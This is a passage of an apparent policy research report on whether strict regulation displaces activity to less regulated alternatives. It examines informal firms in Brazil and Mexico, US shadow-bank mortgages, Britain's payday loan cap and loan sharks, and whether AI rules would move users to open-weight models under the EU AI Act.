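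The state government worked with the researchers to test four approaches on randomly chosen firms. The results below are differences from a control group that got nothing.

| What firms got | Firms | Effect on registration |
|---|---|---|
| A brochure and a helpline | 331 | None detectable |
| The brochure, waived fees and a free accountant for a year | 328 | About 3 percentage points lower |
| A place on the inspectors' list | 577 | 2–4 percentage points higher |
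| A neighbour on the inspectors' list | 593 | None detectable |

The second offer covered fees worth at least R$366 and an accountant worth about R$3,600. Officials expected 15% of these firms to register, but only one took up the offer.

The recurring costs help explain why. A formal firm with two or more employees had to use an accountant, which cost about R$300 a month after the free year ended. Staying formal would have cost a fairly successful firm of that size about 27% of its income. The median firm had only one worker and needed no accountant, so formality would have cost it about 5% of its income, but firms like it still stayed informal.

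The brochure may partly explain the free offer's negative effect. It described the standard route to registration but left out the national scheme for very small firms, which needs no accountant. The government opened that scheme to more firms just after the trial began. De Andrade and colleagues suggest that owners who had just heard about accountants may have missed the easier option and given up. Both groups that got the brochure also came to trust the government slightly less.

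Inspections worked better, but the effect is much larger per extra visit than per firm on the inspectors' list. Being on the list led only 2–4% of firms (11 to 22) to register. Inspectors couldn't find some of the others, and many were closed or already licensed. Municipal inspectors also visited 47% of control firms in a normal year, and being on the list raised the chance of a visit by only 13.5 points. If it raised registration by 3 points, each extra visit raised a firm's chance of registering by about 22 points (3 ÷ 0.135). The published estimates, calculated in a similar way, are 21 to 27 points.

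That calculation treats all visits as equally strict, but the trial's inspectors asked for the municipal licence and tax number, while routine visits usually checked only whether a firm had a permit for its sign. Some firms on the list would have had a visit anyway but got a stricter one because of the trial. If the strictness led them to register, the calculation overstates the effect of the extra visits. The 11 to 22 registrations are equal to only 4–8% of the 269 firms that the inspectors warned. De Andrade and colleagues think their estimate is too low, because some of the inspected firms were already formal. The estimate is also imprecise, with p-values of 0.05 to 0.11 for the municipal licence, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

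Firms on the list were no more likely to have closed by the follow-up survey. The inspectors did shut some informal firms, but de Andrade and colleagues found them open again. Inspections didn't frighten neighbouring owners into registering either, perhaps because those owners didn't notice them. About a third of owners said they never talked about business with other owners.

Inspections appeared to pay for themselves. Each extra registration took about four extra visits, costing R$256 in total, and a typical newly registered firm that declared half its revenue would pay about R$1,140 a year in tax. But almost all the extra registrations were for the municipal licence, and the firms that took one out seem to have been partly registered already, so the government may have gained less tax than that.

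### Off-the-books workers in Mexican firms

Inspections can also target off-the-books work inside registered firms. About one in four workers at registered Mexican firms is informal. The share is 73% in establishments with two to five workers and 7% in those with more than 500. The labour ministry picks worksites at random for its ordinary inspections, and *Increasing the Cost of Informal Employment* (Samaniego de la Parra and Fernández Bujanda, 2024) uses more than 480,000 of these visits to study their effects.

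Ulyssea and colleagues report that after an inspection, informal workers were 6 percentage points more likely to get a formal contract from their employer, but some lost their jobs. One year after their first inspection, firms also had 11% fewer formal workers than similar firms that had not been inspected, and after 18 months they had 15% fewer.

Formal employment fell because Mexican firms use informal jobs as a trial period. In a normal quarter, about 14% of informal workers at registered firms get a formal contract with the same employer, according to Samaniego de la Parra and Fernández Bujanda. A firm with 20 informal workers would therefore move about three to formal contracts each quarter. If an inspection leads the firm to formalise a few, dismiss several and stop hiring informally, it soon has no informal workers left to formalise. Some of the workers it formalised under pressure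 also leave.

A regulator would judge an inspection a success by the number of new contracts in the following month, but a failure by the number of formal jobs a year later. However, the 11% loss covers only the inspected firms. Formal employment in Mexico as a whole fell by less if some of those firms' former workers found formal jobs elsewhere, which a comparison of firms can't fully capture.

Evidence from Brazil suggests that some informal workers would otherwise be unemployed rather than formally employed. When tariff cuts exposed Brazilian firms to more foreign competition, informality rose most in regions with weak enforcement, but unemployment didn't rise there. Formal plants in those regions were also more likely to survive, probably because they could save money by hiring off the books. This doesn't necessarily make weak enforcement the better policy. Ulyssea and colleagues cite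 a model of the Brazilian economy by Dix-Carneiro and others in which stronger enforcement leaves people better off overall, even though more are unemployed.

### What Ulyssea's estimates explain

Ulyssea's estimates of how Brazil's informal firms divide among the three views help explain much of this. Out of every 100 informal firms, free registration would bring in only the de Soto group, about 9, and a small trial could easily miss an effect of that size. A tax cut or cash payment can also attract some of the 42 that stay informal because it is more profitable. Subsidies get expensive, though, because the firms that gain most from evasion will need the largest payments. Strict enforcement could in principle bring in all 51 firms in these two groups, but it could close the other 49, which couldn't survive if they complied.

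The lack of closures in Belo Horizonte is some evidence against this account. If nearly half of informal firms couldn't survive compliance, inspections should have shut down a noticeable number of them. The trial may have missed the weakest firms, because it covered only businesses with fixed premises, not street vendors. Or the inspections may have been too mild to test the prediction, because firms could reopen after inspectors shut them.

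The shares also come from a model of one country, and nobody asked owners of informal firms which group they belonged to. A different model of how firms make this choice could divide the same firms differently, and the shares could also differ in a country with lower taxes or stricter inspectors.

A rival model starts from the fact that many informal owners are doing well. Guo and Lagos Mondragon (2025), in *Learning in the Shadows*, find that 37% of Brazilian entrepreneurs in the top 10% of incomes are informal. In a single year, 27% of these informal high earners move into the formal sector, compared with about 6% of informal entrepreneurs in the bottom 40%. In this model, people start informally because it is a cheap way to find out whether their business is any good, and they register if it is. In data from a single point in time, such owners would be counted as evaders, although many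 will later register.

The two models support similar policies on costs. In Guo and Lagos Mondragon's model, halving the entry cost lowers the informal share of entrepreneurs from 73.6% to 70.3%. Also cutting payroll tax by 20 points for formal firms up to three years old lowers it to 60.0%. They checked the model against the results of Brazil's small-firm scheme, so the model isn't independent evidence that the scheme's cut in entry costs failed.

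### The dispute over Brazil's minimum wage

Labour rules mostly impose recurring costs, so they should be more likely than registration fees to push existing jobs off the books. Suppose a worker adds 1,100 a month to a firm's income, the minimum wage is 1,000 and payroll tax is 20%. Employing the worker formally costs 1,200, so the firm would lose 100 a month. It can instead pay the worker 900 off the books, or not hire anyone.

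Brazil raised its minimum wage by 130% after inflation between 1996 and 2018, which should have created many such cases, but Ulyssea and colleagues call the evidence on informality inconclusive. Parente (2024) found that informal employment rose relative to formal employment, while Derenoncourt and colleagues (2021) and Engbom and Moser (2022) found no effect.

These studies disagree although they use similar methods. A single national minimum wage affects more workers in poor regions, where wages are lower, so the researchers check whether informality rose more in those regions when the minimum went up. Haanwinckel (2024) argues that this comparison can be badly misleading, partly because of errors in the data. If a region's survey sample happens to include too many low-paid informal workers, both informality and the share of workers affected by the minimum wage will seem higher than they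 are, so the two will look connected even if they aren't.

Researchers also have to assume how the effect grows as the minimum wage affects more workers, for example that it doubles when the number of affected workers doubles. They cannot check this assumption against an unaffected region because the minimum wage applies everywhere in Brazil.

Two other studies rely less on comparing regions, and both find that the minimum wage increased informality. Jales (2018) looked for abrupt changes in the number of workers paid just above and just below the minimum, and inferred that informality would be much lower without a minimum wage. This inference holds only if wages would otherwise be spread smoothly around the minimum. Haanwinckel and Soares (2021) simulated the Brazilian labour market and estimated that informality would have fallen by 2.3 percentage points more in the 2000s if the minimum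 hadn't risen.

The evidence therefore slightly favours some displacement over none. But 2.3 points is a small effect for such a large rise in the minimum wage, and informality still fell over the period. Rising education levels may have more than offset the effect of the minimum wage, since informality is much less common among people with more schooling.

Pension contributions may have a larger effect. Joubert (2015) simulated a 5-percentage-point increase in Chile's compulsory contribution and found that informality rose by 12.5% among men and 9.3% among women. Minimum benefits for elderly people who never contributed make the problem worse. These benefits typically shrink as a worker's own contributions grow, so low-paid workers get less back for contributing.

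### How value-added tax passes formality along a supply chain

A firm's choice also depends on whom it trades with. Under a value-added tax (VAT), a registered firm charges tax on its sales and subtracts the tax it paid on its purchases. Suppose the rate is 20% and a registered sawmill sells wood for 100 plus 20 in VAT. A registered furniture maker gets the 20 back as a credit, so the wood costs it 100, while an unregistered one gets no credit and bears the full 120.

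Now an unregistered sawmill offers the same wood for 110. The registered furniture maker would lose 10 by switching, because it could not claim a credit, while the unregistered furniture maker would save 10. Formal and informal firms therefore each prefer suppliers with the same status as their own, so a firm that changes its status gives its trading partners a reason to change theirs.

Ulyssea and colleagues report that de Paula and Scheinkman (2010) found the pattern this predicts in Brazilian data. Firms were more likely to be formal if their suppliers and buyers were, though this alone could reflect differences between industries. Firms were also more likely to be formal where enforcement was stricter on the businesses they bought from or sold to, which is harder to explain without some influence along the supply chain. This is compatible with the lack of any effect on neighbours in Belo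 Horizonte, since two shops on the same street may never trade with each other.

The chain ends at the final customer, who can't claim a credit and so has no tax reason to prefer a registered seller. Naritomi (2018) found that when a Brazilian programme created similar incentives for final sales, firms reported substantially more revenue. Without such incentives, customers put little pressure on businesses that serve the public to register. These include hairdressers and bars, the most common businesses in the Belo Horizonte trial.

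## Do strict credit and banking rules feed unregulated lending?

Lending outside the banking rules is often legal, unlike paying a worker off the books. Governments impose strict safety rules on banks, partly because they guarantee savers' deposits. A lender that takes no deposits can avoid many of those rules. Loan sharks, however, break the law by lending without the required authorisation. A strict rule could send borrowers to either kind of lender, but the evidence on the legal ones is much better.

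### The boundary problem

Goodhart (2008) argues in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* that the boundary problem arises because an effective rule tends to penalise the firms it covers relative to those just outside. Some displacement is therefore a normal sign that a rule works, and a rule that nobody tries to get round may not be constraining anyone.

One of Goodhart's examples is "narrow banking", a proposal to confine protected banks to very safe assets. Suppose a narrow bank can hold only government bonds that earn 3%, so it pays savers 2%. A less regulated rival lends to property developers at 7% and pays savers 4%. In calm years, savers move to the rival. In a panic, they rush back to the narrow bank, and the rival has to sell its assets quickly to repay them. The rule has made the narrow bank safe, but much of the risk has built up at the rival.

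Something similar happened in Britain in the early 1970s, when "fringe banks" outside the official controls financed much of a property boom, partly because of limits on the main banks. When the market collapsed in 1973, the Bank of England organised a rescue of the sounder fringe banks. A 1979 law extended regulation to all banks.

Goodhart and Avinash Persaud had also proposed that banks hold more capital in booms, and Goodhart accepted that this would create a boundary problem too. He expected critics to complain of unfair competition and more expensive loans, and thought they would be right "up to a point". *Border problems* (Goodhart and Lastra, 2010) adds a second boundary, between countries with different rules.

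### American mortgages after the financial crisis

The best measurements of the boundary problem come from the US mortgage market, which Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2017) studied from 2007 to 2015 in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*. They call any lender that takes no deposits a shadow bank. These are legal businesses, and one of them, Quicken Loans, was the country's third-largest mortgage lender in 2015. Shadow banks made about 30% of new mortgages in 2007 and 50% in 2015. Among loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, which serves less creditworthy borrowers, their share rose from about 45% to 75%.

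Over the same period, four changes made mortgage lending harder for banks:

- Banks had to hold more capital, meaning money from shareholders that can absorb losses. A bank that is short of capital can comply by lending less.
- Regulators limited how far banks could count mortgage servicing rights (the right to collect a borrower's payments for a fee) towards that capital. They finalised this rule in 2013.
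- Courts and government agencies pursued lenders over their conduct before and during the crisis. About 98% of the large mortgage lawsuits in the study were against banks.
- In 2011 the government closed the Office of Thrift Supervision, a lenient regulator, and gave its work to stricter ones.

These changes were national, but they affected some banks much more than others, and the mix of banks differed by county. Buchak and colleagues used this variation to check, for all four changes, whether shadow banks grew faster in counties where the main lenders of 2008 were more exposed. The table shows the extra growth in a county one standard deviation more exposed than another, a large but not extreme difference.

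| Change | Extra rise in shadow banks' market share (percentage points) | Extra growth in their lending (% of all 2008 lending) |
|---|---|---|
| More capital | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Limits on servicing rights | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Lawsuits | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| Stricter supervisor | 1.2 | 5.2 |

On average, shadow banks' market share rose by about 20 percentage points, and their lending grew by an amount equal to 27% of the 2008 market. Their share therefore did not rise only because their competitors shrank.

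The timing is also consistent with regulation causing the shift. Shadow banks' share jumped in 2011 in the counties most exposed to the closure of the lenient regulator, and in 2013 in those most exposed to the rule on servicing rights. A weak local economy would be unlikely to produce both jumps in those years.

The estimate for capital is less certain because banks that lost heavily in the crash had to rebuild their capital, and some would have cut lending even if no rule had changed. The lawsuits were also an unusual kind of burden, since they punished past conduct and didn't set a standard for new loans.

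### How much of the growth came from regulation

County comparisons show that tighter rules helped shadow banks, but not how much of their national growth the rules explain. To estimate that, Buchak and colleagues built a model in which banks, online shadow banks and traditional shadow banks compete for borrowers. In the model, shadow banks would hardly have grown if neither regulation nor online lending had changed after 2008. Tighter regulation alone raises their market share by about 12 percentage points, and better online lending alone raises it by about 6. Since the actual rise was about 20 points, regulation accounts for roughly 60% of it and technology for 30%.

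The model infers the effect of regulation indirectly. It assumes that the difference in service quality between banks and traditional shadow banks stayed the same after 2008, and it attributes to regulation any loss of bank customers to these rivals that interest rates don't explain. This would include losses with other causes, such as bank managers no longer wanting the risk, so the 60% could be too high.

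The split also changed as the study developed. In a 2017 version, Buchak and colleagues attributed about 55% of the growth to regulation and 35% to technology, while another of their drafts gave 70% and 30%. Chicago Booth Review's *What's Driving the Growth in 'Shadow Banking'* (2017), which summarises an early version, also gives a different figure for the growth itself, with shadow banks' share rising from 14% to 38%. Regulation accounted for more of the growth than technology every time, so that conclusion seems fairly robust, but the exact percentages aren't.

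Banks made about 70% of mortgages at the start, and in the model, regulation moved about 12 percentage points of the market away from them, a displacement rate of about 17% (12 ÷ 70). This is well above the rough figure of 3–8% for new homes in Brazilian cities that added land-use rules. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, but one would expect more displacement when the alternative is legal and almost as good.

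### Why borrowers moved, and where they couldn't

Lower prices were not the main reason these customers chose shadow banks. Traditional shadow banks charged about 0.03 percentage points less than banks, or about $60 a year on a $200,000 loan. Online shadow banks charged 0.13 points more, or about $260 a year. In the model, regulation hardly raises the price of a bank mortgage, but it makes banks less able to lend to some customers, who then choose from the remaining lenders.

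Many displaced borrowers therefore did not decide to avoid a rule, and may not have known that one had changed. The same could happen to AI users whose provider withdraws a service or turns them away because of legal risk.

Shadow banks only "partially filled" the gaps that banks left, according to the published version of Buchak and colleagues' paper. One reason is that shadow banks have no deposits to lend out. They sold almost all their mortgages soon after making them, whereas banks kept more than 30% of theirs. By 2015, shadow banks were selling nearly half of their loans to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies that buy and guarantee mortgages. A follow-up paper, *Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2022), found that shadow banks replace banks in making loans that are easy to sell, but struggle with loans that a lender must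 fund itself.

Lending outside the banking rules thus depended on government support. These lenders also still faced some limits, because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy only loans that meet their criteria. This may help explain why the loans that moved to shadow banks were not much riskier. Among loans sold to these two companies, shadow banks' borrowers were only about 0.02 percentage points more likely to fall seriously behind within two years than similar bank borrowers.

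Buchak and colleagues warn against assuming that the shift did harm. If a shadow bank fails, the government has no deposits to repay, so the banking system might be safer if more mortgages are made outside it. But if shadow banks depend on government guarantees for their loans, taxpayers still carry some of the risk.

### Britain's cap on payday loans

Payday loans are small, short-term loans at very high interest rates. In January 2015 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) capped their cost so that no borrower would repay more than twice the amount borrowed. It also capped default fees at £15 and limited how often a lender could extend a loan. The danger was that lenders would turn away their riskiest customers, who would then go to loan sharks.

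In its review two years later, the FCA (2017) found large benefits. The cost of a typical loan had fallen from more than £100 to about £60. About 760,000 borrowers were saving a total of £150 million a year, or about £200 each. Default rates in 2016 were about a third of their 2014 level, and debt charities were seeing fewer people with payday debts.

The review found no strong evidence that the cap had increased illegal lending. Among people who applied for a payday loan and were refused, 60% did not borrow at all, and 63% said the refusal was for the best. Only 15% took out another credit product. The remaining 25% presumably borrowed informally, mostly from friends and family. If they did, fewer than 1 in 100 refused applicants (3% of 25%) went to someone who sounds like a loan shark, because according to the FCA's *Shining a light on illegal money lending* (2017), 3% of those who used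 informal sources said the person lent money for a living.

Most of these people therefore stopped borrowing and don't count as displaced. A borrower who was already unsure about a payday loan can give it up fairly easily, whereas a family that can't afford a legal plot still needs somewhere to live.

The evidence has weaknesses. People may hide a debt to a criminal, or not realise that the lender is one. The survey covered only people who had applied and been refused, so it missed people who had stopped applying. Unlike with Brazil's municipalities, there was no uncapped region for comparison, because the cap applied to the whole country on the same day. The FCA says its interviews with debt advisers and community groups can't show how common illegal lending is.

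Two years may also have been too soon to judge. By 2022, payday and similar loans had shrunk from £2.5 billion to £244 million, according to Fair4All Finance's *Access to credit and illegal lending* (2024). Home credit, where agents collect repayments from borrowers' homes, fell from £1.2 billion to £200 million. Credit union lending doubled, but from only about £0.6 billion, and not all of it goes to people who would once have used a payday lender.

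### How many people use loan sharks?

Some later surveys suggest that illegal lending is far more common than the 2017 review implied, but estimates vary widely. Credit Connect's *1.9m have turned to loan sharks in the past 12 months* (2025) reports an Ipsos survey for Fair4All Finance, which works to widen access to affordable credit. The survey put the number of people using illegal lenders at up to 1.9 million, or 4% of adults. *Swimming with Sharks* (2026), by the think tank the Centre for Social Justice, estimates 2 million. The FCA's own survey found 350,000 in 2024, and the Centre for Responsible Credit, which defends strict lending rules, gives about 450,000 from a survey of more than 22,000 people.

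These surveys asked different questions:

| Reported by | Who counts | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Social Justice, from the FCA's survey | People with a loan from an unlicensed or other informal lender | 2024 | 350,000 |
| Centre for Responsible Credit | People who used an illegal lender | Past 12 months | 450,000 |
| Credit Connect | People who used an unlicensed lender or loan shark | Past 12 months | Up to 1.9 million |
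| Centre for Social Justice, from its own poll | People borrowing from someone local who charges interest and isn't a legitimate lender | 2026 | 2 million |
| Fair4All Finance | People who used an illegal lender, or think someone in their household did | Past three years | 3.3 million |

The FCA probably undercounts people who borrow from unauthorised lenders. Its question describes the lender as not authorised by the FCA, but the Centre for Social Justice points out that borrowers often don't know this. Among victims helped by England's Illegal Money Lending Team, which investigates loan sharks, 60% had thought of the lender as a friend before they borrowed.

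The think tank's question could overcount borrowers, since it might include people who borrowed from a neighbour who made a single loan and asked for a little interest. Small mistakes can also distort the results a lot when a survey looks for something rare. In the think tank's poll of 4,103 people, 3.7%, or about 152, said yes. If 2% of the people who had never borrowed this way ticked the wrong box, they would account for about 80 of the 152. Fair4All Finance's question could also overcount borrowers because it asks about the whole household. If three adults share a home and one of them borrows from a loan shark, all three could answer yes.

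Changes over time are more informative, because they compare each survey with its own earlier results. The Centre for Social Justice estimated 1.1 million users in England in 2022 and 1.7 million in 2026. The FCA's figure rose from 200,000 in 2022 to 350,000 in 2024. Illegal lending has therefore probably grown, though nobody knows its size to within a million people. But this growth came at least seven years after the cap, so a more recent cause is more likely.

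### The cap and its rivals

Living costs are one possible explanation, since prices and bills could have pushed more people to loan sharks even under the credit rules of 2014. Everyday expenses were the most common reason victims gave the Illegal Money Lending Team for borrowing, at 36%. England Illegal Money Lending Team's *Loan shark borrowers trapped in ‘silent crisis’, new report reveals* (2026) likewise describes people borrowing through "crisis, not choice".

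Fair4All Finance argues instead that stricter regulation helped create a "credit vacuum", in which poorer households can no longer borrow legally. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, 51% of people who used unlicensed lenders had been refused other credit in the past year. The Centre for Social Justice reports that legal lenders turned down almost three-quarters of the victims of illegal lending who had tried them first.

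The Centre for Responsible Credit disputes that people turn to illegal lenders because they are shut out of legal credit. In the survey it analysed, nine out of ten users of illegal lenders also had credit cards and overdrafts, and three-quarters had recently used other legal credit, such as payday loans or pawnbrokers. It concludes that most had instead run up too much legal debt. It found that gambling, scams and delayed wages or benefits may also play a part.

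Neither set of figures settles whether strict rules push people to illegal lenders. A lender may refuse people because they are already deep in debt, and the debt, rather than the refusal, may send them to a loan shark. Fair4All Finance has acknowledged that it can't show that refusals cause illegal borrowing. But someone who has reached the limit on a credit card can't borrow more on it. Some people who had "maxed out" their legal credit might once have got a payday loan, and a price cap or an affordability check could be why they no longer can.

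Home credit collapsed even though the cap never covered it. The Centre for Responsible Credit attributes this to complaints about irresponsible lending. In the second half of 2020 alone, the ombudsman received more than 10,000 complaints about one home-credit company, Provident. Investors feared the cost of compensation and stopped funding these lenders.

This removes much of the blame from the price cap, but not from regulation as a whole. Borrowers' complaints succeeded partly because the FCA had turned earlier guidance on responsible lending into binding rules in 2014. If the lenders' exit did push people to loan sharks, the more likely cause was the duty to check that a borrower could afford the loan, together with compensation for those who couldn't. That duty also protects people from debts they can't repay, so relaxing it would harm some borrowers.

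The cap probably sent few borrowers to criminal lenders in its first two years. The wider withdrawal of high-cost lenders may have sent more, but the surveys aren't enough to determine how many.

Since January 2025, Canada's general limit on interest has been 35% a year, but payday lenders in provinces that regulate them are exempt. They can charge C$14 for every C$100 borrowed, according to *Understanding Payday Loan Use and Perspectives*, a report from the Financial Consumer Agency of Canada. On a two-week loan, that is equivalent to about 365% a year. People who can't get a loan at 35% may therefore still be able to borrow legally, at roughly ten times the rate. The agency collected its data before the new limit took effect, so the data can't show whether the exemption keeps people away from loan sharks.

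### Legal and criminal alternatives

The harm from displacement depends heavily on where people go. An American who gets a mortgage from a shadow bank pays about the same rate as at a bank and can take the lender to court. Among loan shark victims helped by the Illegal Money Lending Team between 2022 and 2025, 28% had faced harassment or threats of shaming on social media. In the team's 2016 research, which the FCA cites, 5% of victims had considered suicide because of the loan shark. The FCA also heard of illegal lenders who charged less than some legal ones, so price is not always the main problem.

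Shifts to legal lenders are also much easier to measure than shifts to illegal ones. US lenders have to report most mortgage applications, including those made to shadow banks, so researchers could follow the shift county by county. By contrast, estimates of current or recent illegal borrowing in Britain differ almost sixfold. Informal AI use could be both legal and hard to measure, because running a downloaded model is often as legal as getting a mortgage from a shadow bank, but nobody has to report it.

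Some borrowers turn to legal forms of credit that aren't yet regulated. "Buy now, pay later" credit, which lets shoppers delay payment, grew quickly in Britain while it was outside the FCA's rules. The Centre for Social Justice found that 33% of people who used high-cost credit in 2017/18 were using buy now, pay later by 2022/23. But Fair4All Finance reports that 27% of all UK adults were using it by January 2023, so most of these borrowers might have taken it up anyway, rather than as a replacement for high-cost credit. Buy now, pay later also doesn't provide cash, so borrowers can't use it to pay the rent or cover an emergency.

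Criminal lending can also take place inside an authorised company, a form of informality on the intensive margin. Some employees of authorised lenders offer their own money to customers whom the company has rejected. The FCA found that they sometimes use the company's paperwork, so the borrower may not know that the loan is off the books. Stricter lending checks give these employees more rejected customers to approach.

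## Would strict rules move AI use to open-weight models?

If strict rules make hosted models more expensive or less useful, open-weight models are the most obvious alternative. Users can find one with a web search and usually download it legally, whereas finding a loan shark takes contacts and carries real danger. How many users switch will depend on what they lose by switching and whether it frees them from the rules.

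### What changes when a user downloads a model

The operator of a hosted model can check who its customers are, block dangerous requests and close accounts. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers can't rely on these controls once people have the weights, because users can switch off external filters and alter the model itself. Researchers also struggle to find out how many people use an open-weight model and what they use it for.

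The developer can't undo the release of an open-weight model either. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its hosted models, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. It couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could publish a safer version, but nobody would have to install it.

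People with something to hide gain the most from using open-weight models. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. AI rules did not push these users to open-weight models, since the material was already illegal, but their choice suggests that the first users to move under strict rules may not be typical.

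Many people who use open-weight models pay a hosting company to run them. The host can keep records and close accounts much as OpenAI can, if it wants to or the law requires it. If a business moves from Claude to a Chinese open-weight model on an American host, the host can still see what the business does with it. This oversight ends only when users run the model on their own machines.

### The cost of switching in late 2026

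On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337 on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. The best hosted model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that a publicly available hosted model had first reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score 93 days earlier.

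Other measures give longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI uses its own index of general ability, while Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, looks only at cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, only some of which have published questions.

| Source | Comparison | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open-weight model, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
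| Raschka | Best American open-weight model (Amazon Ergo), same day | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry | Cyber abilities | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

Developers can tune a model to public benchmark questions, deliberately or not, so the longer gap on private benchmarks may be closer to what users notice.

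A lag of a few months matters for some uses but not others. A company that ranks job applicants could probably manage with the best model from a few months earlier. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack may need the newest one, so a rule that keeps a dangerous ability out of hosted models could still delay that person by about half a year. It would not stop anyone willing to wait, unless open-weight developers also kept the ability out of their models.

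The averages also hide large differences between tasks. In September, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open-weight model was two points behind Claude Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's general index, at 30% of the price. But on a test of professional knowledge work, Fable 5 led Moonshot's Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, so graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. On a test of finding several facts in a very long text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89%, compared with 41% for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro.

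Running a model yourself lowers the quality further. The best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top of the index, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. If a small recruitment agency with one good computer wanted to replace Fable with an open-weight model, it would have to accept one much weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro or pay a host.

In Mozilla's survey of about 1,400 developers, 27% named computing costs as a challenge with open models, 24% maintenance, 23% the complexity of deployment and 22% a lack of specialised support. Only 17% said the models weren't good enough. More developers used open models (79%) than closed ones (71%), but they got open models into production 12 percentage points less often.

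Strict rules could even push some companies towards hosted models. About a quarter of developers named security, privacy or compliance as a challenge with open models. Closed providers usually include security certification and health-privacy terms, so a hospital that has to document its compliance may find it easier to buy from a provider than to prove that its own server is safe.

The number of users a rule moves to open-weight models depends partly on how many were already close to switching, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company would spend 120,000 a year on staff and hardware to run an open-weight model itself, plus 0.50 per task, while a hosted model costs 2 per task. Ignoring quality, running its own model is cheaper above 80,000 tasks a year (120,000 ÷ 1.50). If a rule adds 0.50 to each hosted task, and the company can avoid that cost by running its own model, the threshold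 falls to 60,000 tasks (120,000 ÷ 2). The rule would move only companies with between 60,000 and 80,000 tasks a year, because larger ones would already have switched to save money and smaller ones would still find the hosted model cheaper. Far more companies could switch if a third-party host sold the same open-weight model by the task, since they would no longer face the fixed cost.

### How EU law treats open-weight models

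The EU's AI Act has one set of duties for general-purpose models and another for high-risk systems. The first set is lighter for open-weight models, but a company does not necessarily escape the Act by downloading one.

The model duties depend partly on how many arithmetic operations the developer used in training, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes two thresholds. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 treat more than 10²³ operations as an indication that a model is general-purpose, if it can also generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act itself presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", which brings heavier duties unless the developer can rebut the presumption.

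Leading open-weight models have tended to fall between the two thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, just over half the upper threshold. Its much rougher estimate for OpenAI's hosted GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵, more than six times the upper threshold. Later open-weight models may have crossed that threshold.

Open-source models below the systemic-risk level are exempt from disclosure and documentation duties unless the developer makes money from them, according to *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025). *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) notes that a strict definition of "open source", which requires developers to release their training data, would exclude most open-weight models. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open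 releases and found that none met the training-data requirement. A looser definition would leave powerful models with little scrutiny.

A company that modifies a model takes on the duties of a model provider only if the modification is significant. Gomes objects that the most dangerous modifications take very little computing power and so don't count as significant. The same rule helps an ordinary business that adjusts a downloaded model to its own documents, because the business doesn't have to answer for how somebody else trained the model.

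None of this removes the high-risk duties, which depend on what a company uses AI for and not on how it got the model.

| What the company does | High-risk duties from December 2027 |
|---|---|
| Summarises meeting notes with a downloaded model | None |
| Ranks applicants with a hosted system that has passed its assessment | Those of a deployer |
| Builds its own applicant-ranking system on a downloaded model | Those of a deployer, and probably those of a provider too |

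The company in the last row has worsened its legal position by switching. It probably has to arrange the assessment that a supplier would otherwise have done, and it may have less information for this if the model's developer was exempt from documentation duties.

Switching can still benefit a company if it makes the breach harder to detect. The company that gains 70 by complying gains only 65 by breaking the law when the chance of detection is 10%. If running a downloaded model on its own server cuts that chance to 5%, it gains 72.5 (80 − 7.5) by breaking the law. Breaking the law is the better choice whenever the chance of detection is below about 6.7%. A regulator can ask a hosting company for its records, but it may learn about a model on a company's own server only from an inspection, a rejected applicant or an employee.

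The company can move the meeting notes in the first row to a downloaded model without any breach, but the high-risk duties never applied to those notes and so gave it no reason to move them.

### Does restriction move risk out of sight?

Gomes argues that restricting access to open-weight models, without offering a supervised alternative, would hide risk instead of reducing it. Some people would turn to informal tools, others would depend more on foreign cloud companies, and demand would shift to providers outside Western rules. Gomes is discussing limits on who can get a model, whereas the AI Act's high-risk duties limit what companies do with one, but both raise a similar worry.

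The best-documented evidence Gomes cites is about chip smuggling. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, and by December 2025 its Justice Department had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of them in about eight months. This is evidence of displacement, but the figure covers only smuggling that the authorities caught. It also doesn't show how many buyers gave up, which we would need to know to calculate a displacement rate. The buyers faced a ban, whereas a company under a costly rule can still comply. But copying a file is much easier than smuggling a chip, so people might evade a ban on open-weight models far more often.

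Gomes's second example is DeepSeek-R1, a strong open-weight model that a Chinese company released in January 2025 despite those export controls. It shows that restricting chips didn't stop a foreign developer from catching up. But it is weak evidence about whether users would leave a regulated service, since many people tried DeepSeek-R1 in countries where no rule kept them from using American models.

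The growth of open-weight models is even weaker evidence. By 2025 the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, though many were variants of the same models and the total doesn't measure how many people used them. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed versions at home. This growth happened without the restrictions that Gomes warns about, so it can't show what effect they would have. It does show that people would have easy access to an alternative if a strict rule were introduced.

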